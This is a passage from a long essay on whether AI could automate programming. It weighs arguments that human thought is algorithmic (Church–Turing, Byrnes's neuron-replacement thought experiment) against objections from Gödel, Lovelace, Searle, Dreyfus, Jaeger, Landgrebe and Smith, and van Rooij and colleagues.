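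If he was right, machines should learn to write code, which people have done for only about 80 years, before they learn to judge what another person really wants. The paradox also undermines the idea that chess is one of the hardest tasks, so a machine that can play it must be close to doing everything else. But the age of a skill is not a reliable guide to how hard it is for AI. Recognising faces is very old, and Santoro and Monin's participants already thought AI could do it nearly as well as people. Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers have chosen to work on and can't be used to predict which ones will turn out to be hard.

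Early AI researchers also reasoned from past successes and made bad forecasts. Their programs could prove theorems in logic, solve algebra problems and play draughts, and many of the researchers assumed that vision and common sense would soon follow. They were wrong by decades, as Simon was about when machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Pessimists have also misjudged the timing, as Hut did with Go. Past successes are therefore a poor guide to when machines will be able to program.

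This argument is more useful against the claim that programming is essentially human. People have called tasks essentially human that machines later took over, and they have said the same of tasks machines still can't do. If they are about as likely to say it in either case, then their saying it of programming is not evidence about whether machines will program, just as winning at chess stopped being evidence of general intelligence. Anyone who thinks machines will never program needs a more specific reason, such as those Brooks and Naur gave.

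A task also stays automated after people have stopped admiring it. When arithmetic came to seem mechanical, nobody went back to hiring rooms full of human calculators. If a coding agent builds, tests and repairs the booking page to the standard the physiotherapist needs, a machine has done the programming, even if everyone later agrees that it took no real thought. People can still say that machines will never program if they use "programming" only for what machines can't yet do, but that definition won't help a programmer whose clients have stopped paying for the work machines can do.

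## The claim that human thought is algorithms and nothing in it is unique

Past successes are weak evidence about programming, so the case that a machine could do it depends mostly on the deductive argument that human thinking is algorithmic. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has popularised a short version of this argument. A critic's blog post, *Yuval Noah Harari’s Bad Argument About AI Ruling The World*, quotes its three steps. The first is that organisms are algorithms shaped by natural selection. The second is that a calculator's material doesn't affect its calculations, since two beads plus two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic. Harari concludes that there is no reason to think that organic algorithms can do things that other algorithms will never match or surpass. *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017) asks what society should then do with all the "superfluous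 people".

Harari's first step is too broad, because organisms also do things other than compute, such as digest food and grow hair. The abacus is a good example for arithmetic, where the result is a number and does not depend on the material, but a wooden stove could not do the work of an iron one. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that programming is more like adding than cooking.

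### What computationalists believe

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, carried out by an algorithm running in the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, supporters mean this literally, not as a comparison with computers. They don't have to believe that a brain can be reprogrammed, since many computing systems can do only one thing. Computationalism was the orthodox view in the study of the mind for many years, but rival theories have challenged it.

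Some computationalists apply the claim that human thought is algorithms to all of mental life, including pain and emotion, and others only to processes such as reasoning and problem-solving. The narrower view is enough for the argument about programming. Someone who believes that no algorithm could feel pain can still accept that an algorithm could find out why a clock change moves every Sunday appointment by an hour.

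### The Church–Turing thesis

Even if the brain runs an algorithm, it doesn't follow automatically that another machine could run it. People often fill this gap with the Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in the mid-1930s. It concerns what logicians call effective methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method:

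- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- It produces the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake.
- A person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
- It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

Long multiplication meets all four. The thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything for which an effective method exists.

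A Turing machine is an imaginary device that moves along an endless tape of squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A fixed table determines what it does. This table, for example, adds 1 to a binary number if the machine starts at the right-hand digit:

| Symbol on the square | Symbol the machine writes | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Moves one square left and uses the table again |
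| 0 | 1 | Stops |
| Blank | 1 | Stops |

Given 1011, which is binary for 11, the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to 1, leaving 1100, which is 12. Turing also proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other Turing machine if someone writes the other machine's table on the universal machine's tape. An ordinary computer can do the same until it runs out of memory.

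Turing didn't think anyone could prove the thesis mathematically, but logicians have little doubt about it. Several of them tried to define effective methods precisely, in very different ways, and all their definitions covered exactly the same calculations.

The thesis is much less useful against the claim that programming is essentially human. People who make that claim usually mean that programming requires insight, intuition or ingenuity, and the thesis covers only methods that require none of these. Pigliucci (2013) complains that defenders of computationalism often cite the thesis as if it proved their view.

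But the fourth condition applies to the person following the instructions, and the results may still look ingenious. Someone who knew no chess strategy could have worked through Turing's paper rules and found a decent move. There might be a method for programming that a patient clerk could follow in the same way, perhaps over millions of years. The Church–Turing thesis does not settle whether such a method exists.

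### From rote methods to physical processes

In 1985, the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version of a different thesis. Its usual modern form is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. If that is true, a computer could simulate a brain whether or not the brain follows anything like instructions.

People often confuse the claim that human thought is algorithmic with the Church–Turing thesis, but nothing Church or Turing proved implies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the claim wouldn't follow even if scientists knew that the brain obeys rules, because there are precisely defined mathematical functions that no Turing machine can compute. Whether a complete neuroscience would need such functions is an open question.

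The same goes for the rest of physics. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation could start in a computable state and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate. Nobody knows whether that starting state is physically possible. A machine more powerful than Turing's is also easy to imagine, though nobody knows how to build one. It could take one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds.

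These exceptions have no obvious connection with brains. Roger Penrose has used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human mathematicians can do more than any Turing machine, but few philosophers or logicians accept this.

Another difficulty is that quantities such as the voltage in a neuron vary continuously, while a digital computer has to round them. Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine therefore can't simulate a continuous system perfectly. But a simulated brain probably doesn't need to be perfect, because neurons are noisy and a real brain has to work despite small random disturbances. A rounding error smaller than the noise should do no more harm than the noise does. The simulated programmer would gradually drift away from the original and might write a different booking page, but the physiotherapist only needs the page to work. The original programmer might also have written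 a different page after a bad night's sleep.

The premise that another machine could run the brain's algorithm is a claim about physics. It fits what scientists know, but nobody has proved it.

### Replacing 99.8% of the neurons

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes a more direct argument in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* (2026). He prefers this wording to "the brain is a computer", which leads people to ask which part of the brain is the software. He compares the brain to a mechanical adder, which has no separate software but still carries out the steps of binary addition.

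Byrnes starts with the neurons that interact physically with the world outside the brain. Most of them are the roughly 200 million cells of the retinas, and a much smaller number drive the muscles. He estimates that they make up 0.2% of the neurons in the central nervous system. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) gives a range of 61 to 99 billion neurons for the brain, which would put the share between 0.2% and 0.33%. Byrnes then imagines removing the other 99.8% and connecting the remaining neurons by radio to an outside computer. He claims that if the computer were fast enough and ran the right program, the person would be as competent as before, and as likely to survive and have children.

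Byrnes points out that this would not work for a spleen, which filters blood, because no program can filter blood by radio. (People can live without a spleen, so kidneys are a clearer example.) One reader objected that doctors can already replace other organs, with artificial hearts and dialysis machines, but not brains. That is true, but a dialysis machine is itself a physical filter that the patient's blood flows through. On Byrnes's account, most of the brain contributes signals, which a computer can also send.

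Harari's argument lacked this reason. Programming is more like adding than like cooking because the information it produces is what matters.

Nobody has tried the operation, though, so it is not evidence that the brain runs an algorithm. Someone who thinks neurons do something no program could reproduce will predict that the patient would collapse. Byrnes's actual evidence is that scientists have long measured neurons and synapses and found nothing that breaks the laws of physics and chemistry. He then cites the Church–Turing thesis to argue that a program could reproduce what neurons do, but that step requires the unproved thesis about physical systems.

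He also mentions psychedelic drugs, whose small molecules bind to receptors in the brain and drastically change people's beliefs and perceptions. This is good evidence that the mind depends on the brain, but weaker evidence that the mind is an algorithm, since drugs would also change a mind that depended on chemistry in a way no program could copy.

### Noise, bodies and rewiring

Byrnes discusses several arguments that a brain is too messy to run an algorithm. One is that neurons are noisy and deal in continuous quantities. He replies that algorithms can use both. The Go programs of 2006 judged positions by playing partly random games. His own examples include Newton's method, which works with continuous quantities. It finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess *x* and repeatedly replacing it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422,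 which is correct to four decimal places. A computer rounds the numbers at every step but can still get as close to the root as anyone wants.

Another reason is embodiment. Some psychologists and philosophers argue that thinking depends on a constant exchange between brain, body and surroundings, and that computationalists overlook this. Byrnes answers that algorithms can have inputs and outputs. That seems enough for programming, where people use their bodies mostly to read a screen and type. A coding agent also interacts with its surroundings when it runs code and reads the result. Having a body may help a human programmer guess that a patient with a bad knee won't want appointments at opposite ends of town, but a machine could learn that from what patients have written.

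Byrnes argues that the brain can be running an algorithm even though it rewires itself as it learns. Many people picture an algorithm as something fixed, but Byrnes says it can do different calculations in different circumstances. AlphaGo's training, for example, was a fixed procedure that kept changing the numbers inside the network, which changed the moves the network chose.

Some critics dismiss the comparison of the brain to a computer as a fashion, since people earlier likened the brain to hydraulic machinery, a telegraph network and a telephone exchange. Byrnes thinks these people were all getting at the same idea, because each of those machines can run algorithms. A reader supported him by pointing out that nobody said the brain was an aeroplane when aeroplanes were the most exciting technology.

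Another reader asked whether the person with the radio could still enjoy a nice cup of tea. That is a question about consciousness, which Byrnes leaves to his other writing. His thought experiment is about competence, and the booking page will work whether or not its programmer is conscious.

### What counts as an algorithm

A commenter complained that Byrnes never defines "algorithm" and gave the example of a knotted wire whose surface repels itself. The wire will untangle, so in a sense it "computes" how to undo the knot. Byrnes, answering another reader, described an algorithm as an information-processing task, something a Turing machine could do. A computer could work out how to undo the knot, but something would still have to move the wire, so untangling is more like filtering blood than like adding.

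Another commenter pointed out that engineers usually write down an algorithm before building a machine to run it, whereas nobody wrote down the brain's algorithm. Byrnes compared the brain to the eye, which evolved before anyone had worked out the principles of optics. A textbook on cameras still explains how eyes form images, and he expects algorithms textbooks to explain the brain in the same way one day.

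That is a much stronger claim than the one about replacing neurons. The brain might work through billions of special cases that a computer could copy but no textbook could explain. The deductive argument would still work, because it only requires that a suitable program exists. But engineers who hope to automate programming by understanding the brain also need an explanation of how it works.

Philosophers have a more radical worry, that a definition broad enough to include brains will include everything. John Searle claimed that a wall runs every computer program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules will match the program's steps. Hilary Putnam defended a slightly weaker version of this claim. If they were right, it would be true that the brain runs an algorithm, but equally true that a wall does.

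Labelling a wall's states to match a program's steps does not show that the wall ran the program. Suppose the program passes through state A, then B, then A again. Someone could watch a wall for three seconds and label its successive states "A", "B" and "A", but they would be choosing the labels afterwards and would already have to know the program's steps. An adder that shows 5 when someone enters 2 and 3 would have shown 7 if they had entered 3 and 4. Nothing in the wall corresponds to entering different numbers.

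David Chalmers and Jack Copeland answered Putnam by arguing that a system runs a program only if it would also have passed through the right states had its inputs been different. Other philosophers require that the states represent something, such as numbers or appointments. Most computationalists think a condition like these solves the problem, though they disagree about which. They can accept that everything runs *some* program, since even a stone runs a one-state program that does nothing. But a wall connected by radio to a patient's eyes and muscles would not guide the patient across a road.

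### Whether the copy would be fast enough

A program could reproduce everything the brain does and still be useless if it ran too slowly. One of Byrnes's commenters imagined that the brain used a quantum process that an ordinary computer could imitate only 100,000 times more slowly. The commenter didn't believe this, but wanted to know how useful Byrnes's claim would be if the brain did work that way. The computer would then take almost 28 hours to reproduce one second of thought, and about 91 years to reproduce an eight-hour working day.

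*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites estimates that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. An American supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Even with the commenter's penalty of 10⁵, that machine could just match the lowest estimate (10¹³ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁸), but it would be a thousand times too slow for the highest. The estimates are very rough because nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry a simulation would have to include.

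The argument requires only that some machine could do the work. If the brain did depend on a quantum process, engineers could try to build a quantum machine instead of simulating the process on ordinary chips. A machine could also be much faster than a simulated brain if it did the work in a different way, as a calculator does arithmetic without simulating a mathematician.

### What might be unique about people

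Nothing in the evidence on neurons supports the idea that brains are made of some special material, which is one of several things people might mean when they call human thought unique. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has about the mass and proportions that its number of neurons would predict for a primate. But it has more neurons than any other primate's brain, about three times as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

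Humans don't have the most neurons of any animal. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the usual human figure. However, 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion, while the human cerebral cortex alone has about 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. People may owe some of their abilities to having so many neurons in the cortex, but engineers can try to match that number.

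A second possibility is that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. Charles Darwin thought the difference was enormous but "one of degree and not of kind". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that he was wrong. They think that many animals can learn how things they perceive are related, but that only people can reason about relations between relations. Even preschool children see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike.

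Some experiments seem to show animals doing this. Apes have passed a test in which an animal that sees a pair of identical pictures must choose another identical pair, and an animal that sees two different pictures must choose another pair that differ. But Penn and colleagues argue that an animal can succeed just by judging how varied each display looks. In one study, two baboons and two people all learned such a task with displays of 16 pictures. When the researchers cut the sample to two pictures, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still recognised "same", but did no better than chance on "different".

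Information theory can explain this pattern. A display of *n* different pictures has log₂ *n* bits of variety, and a display of identical pictures has 0. Sixteen different pictures therefore have 4 bits and are easy to tell from identical ones. Two different pictures have only 1 bit, so a baboon that judges by variety can easily mistake them for "same", whereas a person who understands what "different" means needs only two pictures to recognize it.

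Other psychologists disagree about how large the gap is. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thinks Penn and colleagues may have dismissed animals' abilities too quickly. Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that people are extraordinarily good with relations, but attribute much of this ability to language and other learned symbol systems.

If Penn and colleagues are right, however, their conclusion is a problem for the view that machines can't program. They describe the human advantage as coming closer than other animals do to a physical symbol system, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's term for a system that stores symbols and combines them by rules. Digital computers are the standard example, so on this theory people differ from baboons in a way that makes them more like computers.

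### The same work in a different machine

Human thought might also be unique in how it works. Most computationalists would reply with multiple realizability, the idea that physically different systems can perform the same mental function or do the same work. Putnam argued in 1967 that an imaginary Martian made of silicon could have the same mental states as a person if its states were related in the same way to one another and to what it perceived and did. Philosophers still dispute whether such a creature would feel anything, but there are real examples of physically different systems doing the same work.

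In his work on vision, the psychologist David Marr distinguished what a system works out, the steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. A clerk adding 27 and 15 with a pencil adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. A mechanical adder works in binary, where the sum is 11011 + 01111 = 101010, which is also 42. The steps and the physical parts differ, but the answer is the same. A machine that does a programmer's work has to match only what the programmer works out.

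This shows that to prove a machine could never write the booking page, someone would have to show that no machine can match what people *achieve*. People could be made of a special material, differ in kind from every other animal and think in a way that nothing else does, and a machine might still write the page. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly argues that what matters is whether machines become able to "predict and steer the world", not whether they share every human feature.

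A machine that uses different steps from people may fail on unusual cases, as the simple weaknesses of superhuman Go programs showed. A programming machine has to match people on those cases too, as reliably as its users require.

In some mental tasks, people are far from the limit of what is possible. The newsletter Second Thoughts notes that a smartphone can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers using about as much energy as is in 0.00003 grams of fat. A person using the usual school method would need a million single-digit multiplications, which would take about five weeks at one a second for eight hours a day, and would almost certainly make a mistake. The newsletter's explanation is that people did not evolve to multiply, which is also true of programming.

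Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* uses diving records to argue that opening a competition to more designs can't make the best result worse, because the old competitors can still enter. An unaided swimmer had reached 331 feet and a diver with fins, weights and inflatable bags 702 feet, while people in machines had reached the bottom of the sea, nearly six miles down. Similarly, if some machine could run the brain's algorithm, the best possible machine programmer would be at least as good as a human one, and it would be a strange coincidence if it were no better.

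### From "some machine could" to "we can build it"

Knowing that a program exists is different from having it. A program of only 125 characters takes up 1,000 bits, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible programs of that length, too many for anyone to find a good one by trying them all. Byrnes says that science still doesn't know the brain's algorithm, and the companion page concedes that people are far from understanding the principles behind the brain's hundreds of trillions of synapses.

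AI developers may not need to understand the algorithms behind human thought. Brains evolved without anyone knowing how to make one, and developers of language models don't write out the steps their models follow. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers little by little until its output improves. But training works well only where developers can tell better output from worse, which is easier when code has to pass tests than when it has to meet a client's unstated wishes.

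The deductive argument does not help predict how long automation will take. It was just as sound in 1960, when Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do every human job in an organisation within 25 years. Since then, people have found new algorithms and built faster computers, while human brains and the laws of physics have stayed the same.

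## Arguments that no algorithm could do a programmer's thinking

Someone who rejects the deductive argument can try to name something in a programmer's thinking that no algorithm could do. Mathematicians, philosophers and scientists have proposed several candidates, usually about human thought in general. A candidate counts against machine programmers only if no algorithm can do it and programming requires it.

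### Questions that no program can answer about every program

One candidate concerns programs themselves. Some programs finish and others run forever, for example because they are stuck in a loop. Programmers would love to have a checker that took any program and any input and always reported correctly whether the program would stop. Nobody can write one, as follows from work that Turing published in 1936. The proof is short:

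1. Suppose that someone has written the checker.
2. Use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the checker answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If the checker answers no, Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker answers that Contrary will stop, it runs forever. If the checker answers that Contrary will run forever, it stops.

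The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs and some programs have it while others lack it. Suppose the property is letting a patient book an appointment. For any program P and input x, an engineer could write a booking page that first runs P on x and starts accepting bookings once P stops. If P never stops, the page never accepts bookings. An algorithm that could check every booking page for this property could therefore determine whether any given program stops on a given input, which is impossible.

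No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, and having a human programmer check the machine's code doesn't seem to remove this limit. If a person had a reliable method for every program, they could write it down and a computer could follow it. People don't seem to manage without a method either. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem by trying one combination of numbers after another, and stop if it found one. Fermat stated the theorem in about 1637, but nobody could be sure that the program would never stop until mathematicians proved the theorem in 1994.

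People and machines can still check useful programs, because the two theorems rule out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A practical checker can sometimes return "don't know", and the programmer can then rewrite the code until the checker can verify it. Proving that binary search finishes, for instance, doesn't require solving the general problem. Each round at least halves the range, so once the arithmetic bug is fixed, a search of 1.6 billion entries must finish within 31 rounds.

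The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A program with only 10 bits of memory and no further input has 1,024 possible states. After 1,024 steps, it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. The same check is possible in principle for real computers, but they have so many states that it would take far too long.

Programmers also choose which program to write. The physiotherapist needs one working booking page, and whoever writes it can pick a design that is easy to check.

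### Gödel's theorem and knowing one's own consistency

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier proves that minds are not machines. Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could apply mechanically. If a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to build a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". A consistent system can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas's argument runs roughly as follows:

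1. If a mathematician's mind is a machine, some formal system proves everything that the mathematician can prove.
2. That system cannot prove its own G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician's mind is not that machine, and the same goes for any other machine.

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. But the system is supposed to capture all of the mathematician's reasoning, so they would have to know that nothing they could ever prove contradicts anything else they could prove. People have no such guarantee, as the logician Gottlob Frege found. He thought he had put arithmetic on secure foundations until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction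 in his axioms.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already answered a similar argument. He accepted that every question-answering machine will get some question wrong or never answer it. But he pointed out that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that people give too many wrong answers themselves to feel very superior. Someone who catches one machine in a mistake has beaten only that machine, and another might be cleverer. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a related point in 1962 with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but that hardly shows that they have a superior kind of mind.

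Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and proposed that the brain relies on physical processes that no Turing machine can compute. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Michael Guerzhoy (2026) sorts such arguments by the kind of limit they involve. He notes that on Penrose's view human thought might still be a computation in some sense, but a more powerful one than a Turing machine can perform.

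Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would be about Gödel sentences like G, which clients don't ask programmers to prove. Programmers' need to test their code also shows that they don't know their own reasoning is consistent.

### Lovelace's objection

Turing answered nine objections to thinking machines in the same paper. They included the belief that only beings with souls can think, and an argument from telepathy, for which he thought the statistical evidence was overwhelming. The objection closest to programming came from Ada Lovelace. She wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

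People who use Lovelace's remark against machines argue that a machine does only what its makers tell it to do, and that originating something means producing what nobody told you to produce. Turing noticed that her sentence does not contain the word "only". He also agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing what the evidence of her time supported, and that this left open whether a later machine might think for itself.

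"Telling" a machine what to do can mean telling it how to learn or telling it which action to take. DeepMind's engineers told AlphaGo how to learn Go, but none of them told it to play move 37. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact also sees all its consequences. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed their teachers had planted.

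Most programming needs little originality. A booking page, for example, can follow the usual conventions almost everywhere. Some programming needs new methods, and machines have found some of these. One, found in October 2026, solves the logic problem 3-SAT faster than many computer scientists had thought possible. Even if a machine originates nothing in the sense that people designed its training, it can still supply every new method a programmer needs.

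### The Chinese Room

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied by imagining an oral examination in which the machine has to defend its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Turing thought Jefferson would find such answers hard to dismiss if the machine kept giving them. He also pointed out that people can't feel each other's thoughts either, and usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

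In 1980, Searle used the Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that a computer could give good answers without understanding them. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rulebook specifies, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than this man does. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program works only on the form of symbols, and understanding requires knowing what they mean.

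The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man, the rulebook and the notes together understand Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply think the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't.

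The story also makes the work sound much easier than it is. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce a single word or part of a word. The man would need more than 6,000 years to do these by hand, at one a second without stopping. Our intuitions about a man with a rulebook may be unreliable for a process on that scale.

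Whether AI can automate programming doesn't depend on who wins this dispute, because Searle assumes that the machine performs perfectly. Suppose the people outside pass in requests for software and the man passes back Python code he can't read. The physiotherapist gets a booking page that works. She can also ask why it holds a slot for ten minutes and get a good explanation. Naur's programmers showed that they had the theory of a program by explaining and justifying it, and the room can do that too, so anything the room might lack doesn't affect the code.

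Searle's argument gives no reason to expect that a machine without real understanding will eventually fail at an unusual task. A critic may still reasonably fear this, but the fear is a prediction about performance, which people can test.

### Know-how without rules

Another objection Turing discussed starts from the premise that nobody can write down rules for every situation. A driver may follow the rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal can show both at once. Some people conclude that humans are therefore not machines. Turing agreed that a complete set of rules seems impossible, but he thought these people were confusing rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, with laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person without a complete set of rules of conduct may still obey laws of behaviour.

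Beginning in the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed a much fuller argument based on human know-how, best known from *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He held that people start by following rules and mostly stop as they become experts. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver does it by feel and couldn't state a rule that covers every hill. Dreyfus thought such skill depends on a background of bodily and social experience that nobody can list as facts. He concluded that computers of the time could not have this skill, because they worked by applying explicit rules to explicit facts.

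Dreyfus was largely right about the AI he criticised, and Fred Brooks doubted expert systems for a similar reason. Programming also needs the kind of know-how Dreyfus described, such as the ability to recognise similarities, which Naur thought no list of criteria could capture.

Trained networks undermine the assumption that a computer can have a skill only if someone writes down the rules for it. In 1950, Turing guessed that a program that could pass for human in conversation might need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would have needed fifty years to write it, if they discarded none of their work. He proposed instead writing a simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. He added that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

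Developers of language models do something similar. The computer running a trained model still follows exact instructions, but these are instructions about which numbers to multiply and add, not rules such as "hold the slot while the patient pays". In Turing's terms, the network has laws of behaviour, though no one has given it rules of conduct.

In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks could learn without explicit rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do. He suggested that a network might need a brain-like structure, human needs and a human body to recognise the same similarities as people. This is a better objection to machine programmers than his original one, because an agent that finds the wrong similarities will make changes like team B's. But nothing about algorithms as such prevents training from producing good enough generalisation,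 and whether it does is an empirical question.

### Agency and relevance

Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology in Vienna, argues that algorithms cannot have general intelligence because they are not alive. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence. Three of them, reasoning, problem-solving and some forms of learning, can be formalized and so suit algorithms. The other four are using common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Jaeger thinks algorithms cannot do these, and expects that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will happen in a biological laboratory.

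The argument about goals is that an algorithm has none of its own. A living thing constantly makes and repairs its own body, so even a bacterium has the goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it. People supply an algorithm's objective, its data and the computer it runs on, so it always acts on behalf of someone else.

Programming doesn't require goals of this kind, whether or not a future machine could maintain itself. Jaeger cites an encyclopedia's definition of a software agent as a program that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation. A programmer on a contract also acts on someone else's behalf. The programmer could refuse the job or quit, which matters for deciding who is responsible for the result, but the goal of letting patients book online came from the physiotherapist.

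The argument about relevance is a stronger objection to automating programming. Jaeger says that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and most problems are badly defined. An algorithm, he argues, is confined to a "small world" of data that people have already put into a definite form, and cannot step outside it to decide what matters. Programmers make such decisions all the time. When the payment company changes its message format, someone must work out which of the page's files are affected and ignore the rest.

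The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how a thinker can tell what a new fact changes without checking everything it knows. Guerzhoy notes that solving this problem exactly is computationally intractable in general, but that nobody claims people always do so. A machine therefore only has to match people's rough, fallible sense of what is relevant. AlphaGo's policy network provided such a sense for Go. Coding agents show one when they decide which files to open, though one model Sapunov tested lost track of what it had already found.

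Agents can also learn things that were not in anyone's data, as Monperrus's agent did by probing Telegram. Jaeger might object that Telegram's response was already neatly formatted, but a human programmer would have seen the same characters on a screen.

Jaeger also accepts that algorithms may imitate particular cognitive tasks well enough to outperform people. He and the critics of the "essentially human" claim therefore disagree about programming only if it needs all seven abilities in full.

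### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from mathematics instead. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Complex systems, such as the weather, keep changing in ways that depend on their history, so past data are an unreliable guide to what they will do next. They conclude that nobody can model such a system well enough to reproduce it in a computer, and that machines therefore cannot have general intelligence.

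A machine programmer doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do, which may be impossible for any model. Turing illustrated the difference between predicting and imitating with the differential analyser, an early computing machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for π. But it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an observer would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

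Their approach has also led to a testable prediction. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that it was impossible, for mathematical reasons, to program a machine that could master human dialogue. Language models now pass for human in tests of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the tests were too short to show mastery, but their mathematical argument gave no reason to expect machines to get this far.

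### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is computation and that a program that thinks like a person exists. But they claim to prove that finding it by learning from data is intractable. They conclude that nobody will build such a machine, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" at best. If they are right, the deductive argument can be sound without being of any use to engineers.

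They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of situations and human behaviours from a source D. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*| / |B| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B*ₛ* is the set of those a person might show in that situation. *n* is the length of the situation's description, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. The program only has to beat random guessing by this margin, which is a very low bar. If there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 of them are human-like, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that is right 6% of the time could pass. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every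 attempt.

A problem is intractable if no method solves it in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. A source produces strings of *n* bits, each with the label 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which is the case.
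2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. Run it several times on these labelled strings and test each resulting program on fresh strings.
3. If the best program clearly beats chance, some short program can predict the labels. Otherwise, none can.
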